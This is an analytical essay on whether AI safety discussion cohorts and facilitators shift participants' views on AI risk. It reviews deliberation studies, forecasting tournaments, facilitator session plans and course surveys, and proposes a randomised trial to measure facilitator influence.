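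They applied it to two online Deliberative Polls run with Meta. The 2023 poll was about how generative AI should interact with users. It had 1,529 participants and a control group of 1,094 who only answered the two surveys. The median tau over 44 questions was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, and it was lower for participants on 41 of the questions. These medians mean that about 66% of pairs kept their order after discussion, compared with 69% without it. The larger 2022 poll, about the metaverse, showed a similar difference.

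The discussions therefore reshuffled opinions slightly but very consistently. In the control group, which attended no discussion and received no briefing, nearly a third of pairs still changed places. Many people's answers to such questions are unstable, so if one cohort member moves from 4 to 6 on a survey, the course may not have caused the change.

Control groups also became more alike. The variance of their answers fell by about 6% or 7% on a typical question, or roughly 3% in standard deviation. If the groups Luskin and colleagues studied typically started with a standard deviation of about 0.25, it fell by about 5% on average, and more than half of that fall could come from answering the same survey twice. An AI safety course that finds its members' views converging needs a comparison group to tell how much of the convergence comes from repeating the survey.

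Goyal and colleagues suggest that mixing may be a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting toward the average. But they compared participants across all the discussion groups, and people in different groups can change order just by conforming to their own group. Suppose Ana puts a risk at 10% and joins a group that averages 30%, while Ben puts it at 15% and joins a group that averages 5%. If each moves 40% of the way to their group's average, Ana ends at 18% and Ben at 11%, which reverses their order. Mixing within a single group would be better evidence, since members who all move the same fraction of the way to its average stay in the same order.

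For a third event, on political reform, climate and the economy, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions among American students. A group's average opinion of a proposal rose more when speakers expressed more support for it. A difference of half a point on their three-level measure of support, from neutral to halfway supportive, was associated with a rise of about 0.8 on the 10-point opinion scale. Among members who had said nothing about the proposal, the rise was about 0.6. The association was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced new ideas.

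Software, not a human facilitator, managed the queue in these groups and limited each turn to 45 seconds, so a facilitator's opinions cannot explain the shifts. The briefing still could, because people it persuaded would probably both speak in favour of the proposal and rate it more highly. It could also explain the shifts among silent members, who had received the same material. For cohorts, the finding about silent members is mainly a reason not to judge influence by participation, since a member who says little for eight weeks may be changing their mind as much as the people who talk.

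### Two camps argue about AI catastrophe

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to estimate the chance that AI will destroy civilisation, a question none of these polls included. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later joined mixed teams. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and persuasive explanations.

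The AI experts and superforecasters hardly converged after months of argument, although they were well informed and had money at stake. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

The institute ran an adversarial collaboration in 2023, partly to find out why. The project was smaller and more intensive than the tournament, and the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly about AI. Most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while the 11 concerned participants came largely through the effective altruism community and the project's funder. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 31. The lower figure is comparable to the time an eight-week cohort course requires, and the higher is well above it.

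The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap in percentage points shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The two groups remained very far apart, as the concerned median was still about 167 times the sceptical one, down from 250 times.

Even this small convergence may not be due to the discussions. Several participants credited outside events, and the project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without taking part. During the project, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about the technology. Such news could make people more worried, or reassure them that governments would now pay attention. Each camp also had only 11 people, so its median was the sixth-highest estimate,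 and one person changing their estimate could move it.

The two sides learned each other's arguments and could summarise them well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed. As in Geneva, people could become better informed without changing their position much. A cohort might teach its members a great deal without changing their estimates, and a survey of those estimates alone would not detect this learning.

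### Why newcomers may be easier to move

Discussing AI risk had little effect on participants in these projects, but it may have more effect on newcomers. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration chose participants for their firm views. Most had already met the main arguments, so according to persuasive arguments theory they had little left to hear that could change their minds. Someone who has never considered how an AI system might acquire harmful goals can encounter the idea, several arguments for it and the first objections within a week.

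Having two equal camps probably also limited how much participants changed their views. Every participant had about ten allies, and Asch found that a single ally greatly reduced conformity. A sceptic who became alarmed might also have felt disloyal to their side. In a cohort, a lone sceptic may have no allies, and a newcomer may not belong to a side yet. Neither project had a facilitator with an expert's authority over beginners, so they can't show how much influence that authority would add.

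Both projects tested discussion between people who disagreed but had plenty of time and good reasons to listen. The results fit the Friedkin-Johnsen model better than the simplest averaging models, because it allows people's original reasons to keep affecting them. The averaging models predict that discussion reliably pulls everyone toward a common estimate, which should have happened under these conditions.

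### Peers' future forecasts as evidence

The adversarial collaboration also looked for questions whose answers would change participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One of the informative questions was whether their peers would later update their forecasts. This seems odd, because participants' estimates had changed little after eight weeks of hearing what their peers thought.

The two facts are compatible because a disagreement that someone already knows about gives them no new information. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.10% and thinks there is a 10% chance that other sceptics will become much more worried by 2030. If they do, she expects to raise her estimate to 0.55%, and if they don't, she expects to lower it to 0.05%. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10%, her present estimate. She has already taken her peers' current opinions into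 account, but a change in those opinions would suggest that they had seen something important. This form of peer influence is sensible unless the peers are only reacting to one another, like the rabbits in the earlier example.

Unlike the sceptic, most newcomers don't know what informed people think when they start. In the first session, they may learn that the facilitator puts the risk at 30% and that three other members are above 10%. This is new information, so even a careful reasoner might change their estimate a lot in week one and very little after that. If another member's estimate rises in week five, the rise may reflect something that member has found out, or only the readings and discussions that the whole cohort has shared. A facilitator can help the others judge which by asking the member what changed their mind.

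## What session plans and facilitator guides ask facilitators to do

Most courses give facilitators a written plan with questions, exercises and timings, and some add a guide on how to lead a discussion. These documents show what organisers want to happen in a cohort, though not what does happen. Psychologists have tested conditions similar to many of the practices in them, and the results give some idea of whether those practices would make members conform more or less.

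### How one facilitator runs his sessions

The most recent account is a post on BlueDot Impact's blog by Chris, a facilitator who trained as a doctor. The post is undated but was online by August 2026, and it describes what he does now. His sample messages are for a biosecurity cohort, but his advice is for new facilitators in BlueDot's programmes generally.

In the days before a session, he copies interesting quotes and open questions from the readings into the group's shared document and encourages participants to do the same. He also writes his own answers to the exercises. Having what he calls a "correct" answer makes it easier for him to challenge participants constructively.

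A prepared answer helps the facilitator catch mistakes when the exercise is to explain how a training method works. On a question of judgment, such as how likely a catastrophe is, it could make participants more likely to conform, because a challenge from an expert can sound like a correction. The facilitator's early notes could have a similar effect if participants see what he finds important before they add their own. Adding his notes last would avoid this.

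During discussions, participants raise a virtual hand, and Chris sometimes calls first on someone who hasn't spoken yet. After someone has talked for a minute or two, Chris raises his own hand as a signal to finish. If they carry on, he summarises their point and moves to the next speaker. Similar rules may have helped the minority side in the Yale experiment, so Chris's rules could weaken conformity. But a time limit can be harder on members who disagree with the reading. Someone who agrees with it can refer to it in a sentence, while an objection nobody has read may take three minutes to explain, and the group may then hear the end of it only in the facilitator's words.

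Chris tells participants that his main goal is for them to learn as much as possible. He does not advise facilitators on whether to share their own opinions.

### A session minute by minute

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) sets out every session of the AI Alignment course that began in March 2024. BlueDot replaced these plans in June 2024 and no longer runs the course. The second session, "What is AI safety?", lasts 110 minutes and covers several cruxes.

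Members spend the first five minutes silently writing questions or comments next to their names in a shared Google document. They then read each other's entries for two minutes and discuss them for eight. The facilitator can turn some of the questions into extra statements for the next exercise, and this is the members' main chance to influence what the group discusses.

At minute 15, members vote on six statements. Two are reassuring: that good AIs will protect us from bad ones, and that people won't hand control to systems they don't understand. Others are more worrying, such as the claim that AIs will compete with humans for resources. BlueDot tells members they don't need much evidence and encourages them to follow their "gut response".

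Voting gives everyone a position before the discussion, which should weaken conformity, but the votes appear beside members' names in a table that everyone can see as it fills up. Someone unsure about the statement on resources may see six others agree before choosing, much like Asch's student, who answered next to last. Hiding the votes until everyone had finished would avoid this. BlueDot also doesn't specify whether the facilitator votes. If the facilitator does, the group will see an expert's answer to each crux before discussing it.

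Members then spend ten minutes in pairs, looking for differences in their votes and the beliefs behind them. This should weaken conformity, since Asch's students rarely gave in to a single opponent. When the group reconvenes for 15 minutes, BlueDot suggests that one or two participants begin by summarising what their pair discussed, so that a member speaks before the facilitator. Everyone then has three minutes to write down a takeaway, with prompts about where they have changed their opinion or become more confident, and what new uncertainties they have.

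The group doesn't vote again after the discussion, so the document records members' opinions only from before it. A second vote would take only a minute or two. If members voted privately both times, the facilitator could see whether those in the minority had changed their minds.

After a five-minute break, members discuss cases in which an AI system did something its designers didn't intend. In pairs, they take turns teaching each other a case they researched beforehand, with seven minutes each. Over the next 21 minutes, two to four people explain their partner's case to the whole group, and the partner, not the facilitator, says whether the explanation is accurate. The last 15 minutes are for written takeaways, feedback and a short closing discussion.

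When members teach each other different cases, they have to share information that the others lack, which groups in the hidden-profile experiments mostly failed to do. But every case is an example of AI going wrong, and persuasive arguments theory predicts that such a one-sided exchange will polarize the group. If half the members instead researched a safety method that worked, or a predicted failure that didn't happen, the group would hear arguments on both sides.

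The activities take 100 minutes, including the break. Members spend 49 minutes in whole-group discussion, 24 in pairs and 18 writing alone. This gives the facilitator fewer chances to dominate than in an ordinary seminar.

### Three other plans

*Running Program Sessions* is a guide for facilitators of an eight-week introduction to effective altruism. *Week 5* plans a 90-minute session on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. Feng's *AI, AGI, AI Safety* outlines the first meeting of an eight-week university course that requires no preparation. All three are undated, though *Running Program Sessions* links to a paper from 2019 and so can't be much older than that. It is unclear whether anyone still uses any of them.

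| | BlueDot Impact, session 2 | *Running Program Sessions* | *Week 5* | Feng, session 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks first | Members, after writing | Usually the facilitator, who starts each topic | Members, in a check-in round | The facilitators, on their background and motivation |
| Views written before discussion | Yes, by name | Only in some exercises | Yes, by name | A short survey, after the introductions |
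| Who chooses the questions | BlueDot, with room for members' questions | The guide, with room for the facilitator's | Organisers and members | The facilitators |
| Facilitator's part in discussion | Gives instructions and asks for summaries | Restates points, corrects errors, may give an opinion | Mostly organises the session | Not specified |

None of the four requires members to argue for a side they didn't choose, although *Running Program Sessions* lets facilitators play devil's advocate themselves.

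Feng's order of activities could affect the survey answers. Participants fill in the survey about 15 minutes into the meeting, after hearing why both facilitators care about AI safety and discussing their own expectations with the group. If some of them already report more worry than they felt that morning, a comparison with a later survey will miss that change. Sending the survey out the day before would solve the problem.

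In *Week 5*, members can write their own statements to vote on and add new answer options, which gives them more control over the discussion than BlueDot's plan does. If a vote shows no major disagreement, they can quickly move on to the next statement, which saves time but can leave a shared mistake unnoticed. For example, seven members who have just read that current tests can't detect deceptive AI will probably agree, and the group may never ask whether the reading was right. *Running Program Sessions* suggests a better response: "Seems like we agree on this, what are some reasons we might be wrong?" A member with private doubts can answer that question without opposing the group.

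In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that BlueDot also tried different voting statements because participants in some cohorts agreed "probably too much". Jones wanted livelier discussion, but more divided votes should also weaken conformity, because Asch's students yielded much less when the majority wasn't unanimous. But a cohort may then spend little time on the questions where everyone agrees, even if the same essay persuaded them all.

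Jones also found that facilitators got more productive discussions by asking how to improve a proposal than by asking whether it was useful or why it might fail. He may well be right, but asking for improvements assumes that the proposal is worth improving. A member who thinks the problem is unlikely to arise has little to contribute. The first session of the March 2024 course included a 45-minute role-play with a similar limitation, in which a company is about to release an AI that can do many remote jobs and the cohort has 24 hours to respond. Members can disagree about the plan, but the exercise doesn't let them question whether such a system is coming.

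### Key points and independent opinions

Organisers want participants to learn certain ideas and to think for themselves. *Running Program Sessions* tells facilitators that their goal is "not to teach the content of the week" but to get participants discussing it. It also states the hope that each cohort will learn a lot about effective altruism, "specifically the key points we've identified".

The key points include both definitions and positions. In the week on existential risk, participants are meant to learn what counts as an existential catastrophe and that reducing such risks is a "very neglected" cause. A participant could understand the second point and still disagree with it, but the list doesn't distinguish understanding from agreement.

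The guide supplies answers to some of the discussion questions. In week one, participants consider James Orbinski, who had too many casualties to treat and had to choose among them. The facilitator asks whether our limited resources mean that we should prioritise as he did, and the printed answer is "Yes!" A facilitator who treats this as the required conclusion may keep asking until somebody says it, which would probably strengthen conformity. The guide is much more neutral on other subjects. When a cohort discusses eating meat, facilitators should remind participants that the purpose is "not to convince participants of specific moral convictions".

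The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Guidance on being a facilitator* has the same two aims. Its key points help facilitators with "steering the discussions towards the main takeaways", and it asks them to set an example of good reasoning. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a course that held its last round in February 2025, promised a facilitator who would help participants "develop your own views". It also described reducing catastrophic AI risk as one of the world's most important and neglected problems.

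These aims are compatible, since a person with a firm opinion can still help others think, but they conflict when a discussion moves away from a key point. If a cohort has ten minutes left and starts to doubt that AI risk is neglected, the facilitator can either let the group explore the doubt or steer it back. Steering makes the facilitator more like the Yale moderators who argued for an option.

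*Running Program Sessions* lets facilitators share their opinions but asks them to distinguish between explaining a basic idea of effective altruism, explaining what some people believe, playing devil's advocate and giving a personal opinion. This may help participants decide how much weight to give a statement. The guide also warns facilitators that they have "quite a lot of power" over the group's culture through their tone of voice, body language and enthusiasm. For example, a facilitator who labels every opinion correctly can still show approval by leaning forward when someone agrees.

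The guide has several prompts for bringing out disagreement. When most speakers have taken the same view, the facilitator can ask whether anyone disagrees, which should weaken conformity if someone speaks up. The facilitator can also describe a view as unconventional and ask whether that should make the group worry that it has made a mistake. This reminds members what outsiders think when the whole group has reached a strange conclusion, but it adds to the pressure on the cohort's only sceptic when the view is theirs.

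In one exercise from week seven, participants have a minute to estimate how many people died of malaria in a given year. They then agree on an estimate with a partner, and the facilitator reveals the answer. Participants can see whether moving toward their partner's estimate made them more accurate, which they can't do with a forecast of AI catastrophe. A cohort could use the same exercise with AI questions that have already been settled, to learn whose judgment deserves weight.

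Facilitators are also asked to spend at least 20 minutes of each early session helping participants get to know one another, partly because people who like the community seem more likely to stay. The laboratory experiments don't settle whether closer ties increase conformity, and participants who feel comfortable may find it easier to disagree.

### Choosing and training facilitators

AI Safety Fundamentals required its facilitators to know the curriculum and have worked in a relevant area, such as machine learning or public policy. Research experience in AI safety and contacts in the field were advantages. For its round from November 2025 to February 2026, the AI Safety, Ethics and Society course asked for significant prior engagement with AI safety and enthusiasm for helping newcomers, and interviewed applicants for half an hour. Neither course lists a particular view of AI risk as a requirement.

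Requiring expertise probably strengthens a facilitator's influence, as Park's experiment suggests, though much of that influence may come from reasonable deference. Some local organisers expect less expertise. *I made an AI safety fellowship* reassures new facilitators that they don't have to know everything and can draw on the group's knowledge. Participants may defer less to these facilitators but may also get worse answers to their objections.

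In the optional one-hour workshop of 2021, facilitators discussed good practice and role-played a difficult discussion. AI Safety, Ethics and Society also provides an hour of training. BlueDot's course is longer and teaches the skills needed for "engaging and effective discussions", according to BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator Training*. The readings in *Unit 1* are about how people learn, while *Unit 2* covers questioning techniques and the difference between an instructor and a facilitator. None of the titles mentions conformity or how facilitators should handle their own opinions, though the facilitator's handbook, which appears in both units, may discuss them. Local groups can use the training materials too, so any gap in them could also affect cohorts outside BlueDot.

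### Putting cohorts together

In 2021, the organisers grouped participants by experience and career level. This may strengthen conformity, because members with similar training are likely to see each other as peers and to know similar arguments. AI Safety, Ethics and Society instead aims to pair facilitators with participants from diverse backgrounds, who are more likely to raise objections the others haven't heard.

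AI Safety Fundamentals told facilitators that it would try to match them with people they might want as "future collaborators or colleagues". This gives participants another reason to impress the facilitator. Similarly, BlueDot Impact asks independent groups that use its materials to mention any "standout participants" it should know about.

After its rounds in winter 2023 and summer 2024, AIS Collab Germany recommended grouping people by when they are free. This is closer to random assignment than the other methods, so it would make influence easier to measure. However, people who are free on a weekday afternoon may differ from those who can meet only at night. None of these methods groups people by their views on AI risk, so whether a cohort has no sceptics, one or two depends mostly on luck.

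The number of cohorts each facilitator leads also matters for research. AIS Collab Germany had nine moderators for nine groups in summer 2024, which probably rules out a comparison like the one in São Tomé and Príncipe. AI Safety Fundamentals published pay rates for facilitators with up to ten groups, and that arrangement would suit such a comparison much better.

Participants in the March 2024 course could switch cohorts for a week or permanently. Meeting a different group may weaken conformity by showing members that not everyone shares their usual cohort's opinions. Switching also means that researchers would need to know who attended each session, not just which cohort each person joined.

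### What organisers count as success

Jones judged the March 2024 course by its attendance, ratings and projects. About 74% of participants attended the last discussion session, up from an estimated 44% a year earlier, and 36% submitted a project. The main readings scored 4.35 out of 5 on average. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) used similar measures for the next round, in which half the participants completed projects. AIS Collab Germany also asked participants about their career plans and the quality of their moderators. In winter 2023, when roughly 18 of the 63 active participants gave feedback, moderators scored about 4.3 out of 5.

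These are sensible ways to find out whether people value a course, but a cohort whose members all adopted the facilitator's opinions could do well on all of them. Organisers could also ask members in the final survey for the best argument against their own view. People who had just gone along with the group would probably find this harder to answer than people who had weighed both sides.

### From the plan to the room

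Facilitators don't have to follow these documents closely. BlueDot and AI Safety, Ethics and Society let them adapt the plans, Chris changes the timings when a discussion is going well, and *Running Program Sessions* describes its advice as suggestions. A facilitator could skip the vote, or talk for most of the 15 minutes that BlueDot set aside for the group.

Recordings would show how often this happens. BlueDot Impact's *What is a lead cohort?* says that BlueDot usually records certain cohorts to improve its courses. Jones used some of these recordings to learn that small cohorts want more whole-group discussion and large ones want more time in smaller rooms. Only core staff can watch the recordings, and BlueDot deletes them after the course. This protects participants' privacy but prevents outside researchers from using the recordings to study influence. Before deleting them, BlueDot could,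 with participants' consent, have someone measure how long facilitators speak and how they respond to worried and sceptical remarks. However, people who know they are on camera may disagree less openly than usual.

The shared documents might be easier to study. Google Docs keeps a history of edits, so a researcher with permission could recover the order in which members voted on each statement. If late voters sided with the majority more often than early voters did, seeing the table may have influenced them. A better test would be to randomly assign some cohorts to vote on a form that hides other members' votes, then compare agreement rates between the two groups of cohorts.

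## Surveys of views on AI risk before and after courses and events

Recordings and shared documents could show what members do in a session, but organisers have to ask members whether their views have changed. Few courses have published the answers. The clearest figures for AI safety cohorts are from 2021. More recent figures come from courses for teenagers that were only partly about AI, and from a public talk with no cohort.

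### The 2021 survey

EA Cambridge, the effective altruism group that ran AGI Safety Fundamentals, surveyed participants after the summer 2021 round. By mid-November, 83 of the 168 people it had accepted had responded. Of these, 42% said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 49% reported no change, 5% said they had become less concerned and 4% were unsure.

Participants who had become more concerned said they better understood the many ways AI could cause harm and how few people were working to prevent it. Those who had become less concerned generally felt they understood the subject better and had noticed how much researchers disagree. These answers sound more like learning than pressure, though people who absorb a view from their group can usually give a reason for it too. Some participants also commented on the group itself, saying that the sessions treated the risks as serious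 and not as science fiction, which helped them see the risks as real. But seriousness among people who chose to take a course on AI safety is weak evidence that the danger is real.

About 83% of respondents felt comfortable contributing to discussions, 11% felt they "kind of" could, and 2% felt they couldn't. Some felt less knowledgeable or more junior than the rest of their cohort. Theories of conformity suggest that these members would be the easiest to influence, but EA Cambridge didn't report whether their concern changed more than other members' did.

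The 85 people who didn't answer could change the result a great deal. If all 83 respondents answered the question about risk, about 35 of them had become more concerned. That is 21% of all 168 participants if no nonrespondents became more concerned, and 71% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to become more concerned, the figure would be about 31%. About 120 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions, so at least 37 of the nonrespondents were regular attenders rather than dropouts.

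The survey also relied on memory, because participants reported how their concern had changed instead of rating it before and after. EA Cambridge measured career plans in a similar way. Respondents put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68% on average and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course. The organisers asked both questions afterwards because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. That worry is reasonable, but relying on memory causes other errors. After seven weeks on a subject, some people may assume it changed them and remember their old view as further from their new one than it was. Others may forget that they ever thought differently. Researchers could avoid both problems by surveying people before the course and keeping the answers from whoever selects applicants.

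### Leaf's courses for teenagers

Leaf, which runs courses for talented teenagers on tackling global problems, had 367 students in summer 2025. The course took five hours a week for five weeks. Students rated how highly they would prioritise each of 13 causes. Among the 119 who completed the final survey, the average rating for risks from AI rose from 3.29 to 3.61.

These students may not have been in small cohorts, and many of them were not studying AI. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* says that facilitators hosted weekly calls with about five students in early 2024. But before the summer 2025 round, a funding application on Manifund, a charitable fundraising site, described a plan to make discussion groups five times larger. It listed three existing courses on mathematics, biology and history, and one on AI. The rise of 0.32 therefore can't be treated as the effect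 of a small AI safety cohort, since a biology student who had a single conversation about AI might have contributed to it.

The 0.32-point rise is also hard to interpret because the published analysis of the survey doesn't give the end points of the priority scale or the results of the paired t-tests it mentions. With 119 people, whether the rise could easily be due to chance depends on how much individual changes varied. If their standard deviation was 1.2 points, the rise would be nearly three times its standard error and unlikely to be chance, but if it was 2 points, the rise would be less than twice its standard error. The average rating for preventing pandemics and other biological risks rose more, from 2.97 to 3.53, while ratings for human rights and for health and poverty in poorer countries fell slightly. The students seem to have moved toward some, but not all, of the causes that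 effective altruists favour.

The same analysis concludes that students' views barely changed on another question, whether people trying to do good should follow evidence even when they emotionally prefer something else. It bases this mainly on a correlation of 0.98 between answers before and after the course. That figure is doubtful for several reasons:

- It is extremely high for one survey question asked twice. If answers were equally spread both times, with a standard deviation of one point, it would mean that only about five of the 119 students moved by a single point.
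- The analysis gives the same figure, 0.98, for the correlation between how much of the course students completed and how likely they were to recommend it. Two such different relationships are unlikely to be equally close, so one of the figures may be a mistake.
- A high correlation doesn't show that views stayed the same. If every student had moved up by exactly one point, the correlation would be 1.

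A more basic problem, raised in a reply to the analysis, is that students already agreed with the statement at the start, averaging 6.05 out of 7, so agreement had little room to increase (a ceiling effect). The analysis describes a six-point scale, which is another reason to check the figures against the raw data. Ceiling effects could easily occur in surveys of AI safety courses, because someone who already "strongly agrees" that AI is dangerous can become much more worried without changing their answer. A question that asks for a probability leaves more room to show such a change.

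The result was very different by winter 2026, when Leaf reported that 82.5% of students on its four courses said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier survey, which asked different students a different question. Leaf thought the winter students had arrived more open-minded. But Leaf didn't report which way their views had shifted, so the 82.5% could include students who became more worried about AI, students who became less worried, and students who only moved pandemics from third place to second.

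### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares used a better measure for the event they studied in March 2026, because attendees answered the same anonymous questions just before and just after it. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then interviewed him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys and gave answers that Kestin and Soares could match.

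Respondents' average estimate of AI risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times. The change was larger among people who had heard less about the subject before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
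| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups began with similar estimates, so lower starting points don't explain why estimates rose more among the less familiar attendees. The pattern fits persuasive arguments theory, since people who know the subject well have fewer new arguments to hear. Only two experts changed their answers, so the expert row is weak evidence that the event reassured experts.

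The two surveys were only an hour apart, so AI news is less likely to explain the change than in course surveys. Random variation in answers is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have produced about as many falls as rises. But attendees had just listened to one of the book's authors, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, even on an anonymous form. They consider the change a genuine update partly because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. A persuasive speaker and a sympathetic audience could produce both changes, whether or not the arguments were sound. Nobody surveyed attendees again later, so it is unknown whether the rise lasted.

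The figures are also conditional estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because the question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A cohort that spent three weeks on regulation might therefore become more hopeful about the future without changing its answer.

The audience was unusually worried before the event, when 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but people who go to an evening talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably have stronger opinions than most. People with no interest in the subject might respond quite differently to the same talk, or to a course.

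People's views on AI risk can change considerably without a discussion cohort. A third of matched attendees raised their estimate after an hour-long talk. In Wilson's pilot study, half the subjects became more concerned after reading a three-minute article. In the 2021 survey, 42% became more concerned after seven weeks of readings and discussion. These figures can't be ranked because the questions and the people differed. But if a talk or an article can change views this much, a similar change at the end of a course isn't evidence that the facilitator or the other members had any influence.

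### Newer courses and missing comparison groups

To measure how a cohort affects its members, researchers need a comparison group of people who didn't join one. A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including BlueDot Impact, found that none had published a comparison group and only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. The audit mostly examined whether the programmes help people find jobs in AI safety, but these gaps also affect any claim about how the programmes change participants' opinions.

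Many organisers don't report whether participants' opinions changed. Jones, for example, didn't compare participants' views of AI risk before and after BlueDot's June 2024 course, but he considered it a common failure that participants didn't grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. Without a separate test of understanding, an organiser might also count as a failure someone who understood the argument but rejected it. The latest public figures from Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* also cover completion and satisfaction rather than changes in opinion. In summer 2026, 364 students earned certificates and gave the courses 8.7 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend them.

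In Harvard (2025)'s evaluation of a course on AI alignment and safety, 44 of the 65 students replied, and only 35 of those gave the course an overall rating. If some respondents to the 2021 survey also skipped the question about risk, fewer than 83 people answered it, and the true range is wider than 21 to 71%.

Leaf has tried a comparison group once. In 2023, it followed up applicants to a residential programme after three months and compared those it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. Leaf found some positive changes but called the results disappointing for the money spent, and it didn't publish the figures. The comparison persuaded the organisers to stop giving priority to residential programmes, which good ratings from participants might not have done.

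AI safety courses could copy this method fairly easily, because many already score their applicants and have more of them than places. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be similar. But rejection may itself change people. Yale EA suspected that people it had turned down for its fellowship became less likely to get involved, and a rejected applicant to an AI safety course might decide that the whole subject is overblown. The course would then appear to have raised concern about AI risk, even if the difference came from rejected applicants becoming less concerned. The comparison also measures the effect of the whole course, so it can't separate the facilitator's influence from that of the readings or the other members.

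### The reflection problem

Results for individual cohorts would help show whether the readings or the cohorts themselves changed members' views. In 2021, 28 facilitators led 33 cohorts, but EA Cambridge published only one set of percentages for all of them. An overall figure of about 42% becoming more concerned could mean that about two members of every five-person cohort did, which would make the readings a likely cause. The same figure could mean that everyone became more concerned in 14 cohorts and nobody did in the other 19, in which case something about the cohorts must have mattered.

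When results are reported by cohort, a close match between each member's final view and the cohort's average final view may not be due to peer influence. Members may be responding to the average, but the average also consists of their own views. The economist Charles Manski described this difficulty in 1993 and named it the reflection problem. Similarly, someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, and doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell which is causing the other to move.

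Manski distinguished three reasons why people in a group might end up alike. They may respond to what the others now do or think. They may respond to what the others were like beforehand, including their backgrounds. Or they may resemble each other without responding to each other, because they had similar backgrounds or the same surroundings, which in a cohort would include the facilitator.

A simple model shows why the first two are so hard to separate. Suppose that a member's final view depends on their own starting view, the cohort's average starting view and its average final view:

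final = a + b × own start + c × average start + d × average final

Averaging this equation over the members gives an expression for the average final view that contains only starting views. Substituting it back leaves:

final = a/(1 − d) + b × own start + k × average start

where k = (c + b × d)/(1 − d). The data can provide b and k, but not c and d separately. If b is 0.6, for example, k is 0.2 when c is 0.2 and d is zero, and also when c is zero and d is 0.25. In the first case, members respond only to where the others started. In the second, they respond to where the others end up, so changing one member's mind would lead the others to change theirs a little too. An organiser wondering whether to spend an extra hour with one unconvinced member would want to know which is true.

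If the organisers formed the cohorts at random, k is enough to show whether peers matter at all. Researchers used this approach for the tables in the 19 American cities. A facilitator who calms a whole cohort would still make its members' final views more alike, but with random assignment, such facilitators are no more likely to get worried cohorts than sceptical ones, so on average their influence would not distort k.

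### A trial of facilitators who state their views

A randomised trial could measure the facilitator's influence as well. Applicants would first give their views in a private survey. A random draw would then place them in groups of six and give each group one of three versions of the course:

- a cohort whose facilitator states their own view on each crux in the first session;
- a cohort whose facilitator keeps those views private;
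- the same readings and written exercises, without any meetings.

Facilitators would also record their views before the first session. In the first version, they would give their real opinions, so the trial wouldn't require anyone to mislead participants about a subject that might affect their careers. Each facilitator would lead one cohort of each kind, because otherwise the more charming facilitators might, by chance, mostly be the ones who stated their views.

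The trial would need both sceptical and worried facilitators. Their effects could cancel out in the average, so researchers should measure how far participants move toward their facilitator's recorded view, as in the domination measure adapted from the Deliberative Polls. Extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people repeat a survey. This could also look like movement toward the facilitator, but it should happen equally whether or not the facilitator had stated a view.

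Comparing cohorts whose facilitators state their views with cohorts whose facilitators are told not to would show the effect of stating a view. Some facilitators in the second group might still reveal their opinions by their tone or by how long they spend on each argument. To check for this, participants could guess their facilitator's view at the end of the course. If participants in both groups guess equally accurately, the two kinds of cohort did not differ much, and finding no effect would be only weak evidence that stating a view doesn't matter.

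A comparison group that only does the readings would show how far views change without meetings. Sorting these readers into groups of six that never meet would also show how much groups differ by chance after the same readings. If the real cohorts differ from each other much more than these groups do, something in the meetings caused it. Participants should also take a test of the main arguments on both sides, because this comparison can't show whether the cause was good arguments or a wish to fit in. If a cohort's views shift a lot but its members understand the arguments no better than the readers do, they have probably been deferring.

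Participants would repeat the private survey in the last week and six months later. Outside researchers should hold the answers, because people who hope for a job or a grant may not be honest with the organisers. The later survey would show whether a change lasts after the meetings stop. By then, some participants will have joined AI safety groups and met many more people who share their facilitator's opinion. If those who heard their facilitator's view were also more likely to join, these new contacts would account for part of the difference at six months, so the survey should ask about them.

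News about AI shouldn't create a difference between the three groups unless cohorts discuss it in their meetings and draw conclusions that people reading alone don't. That difference would be a real effect of the cohort.

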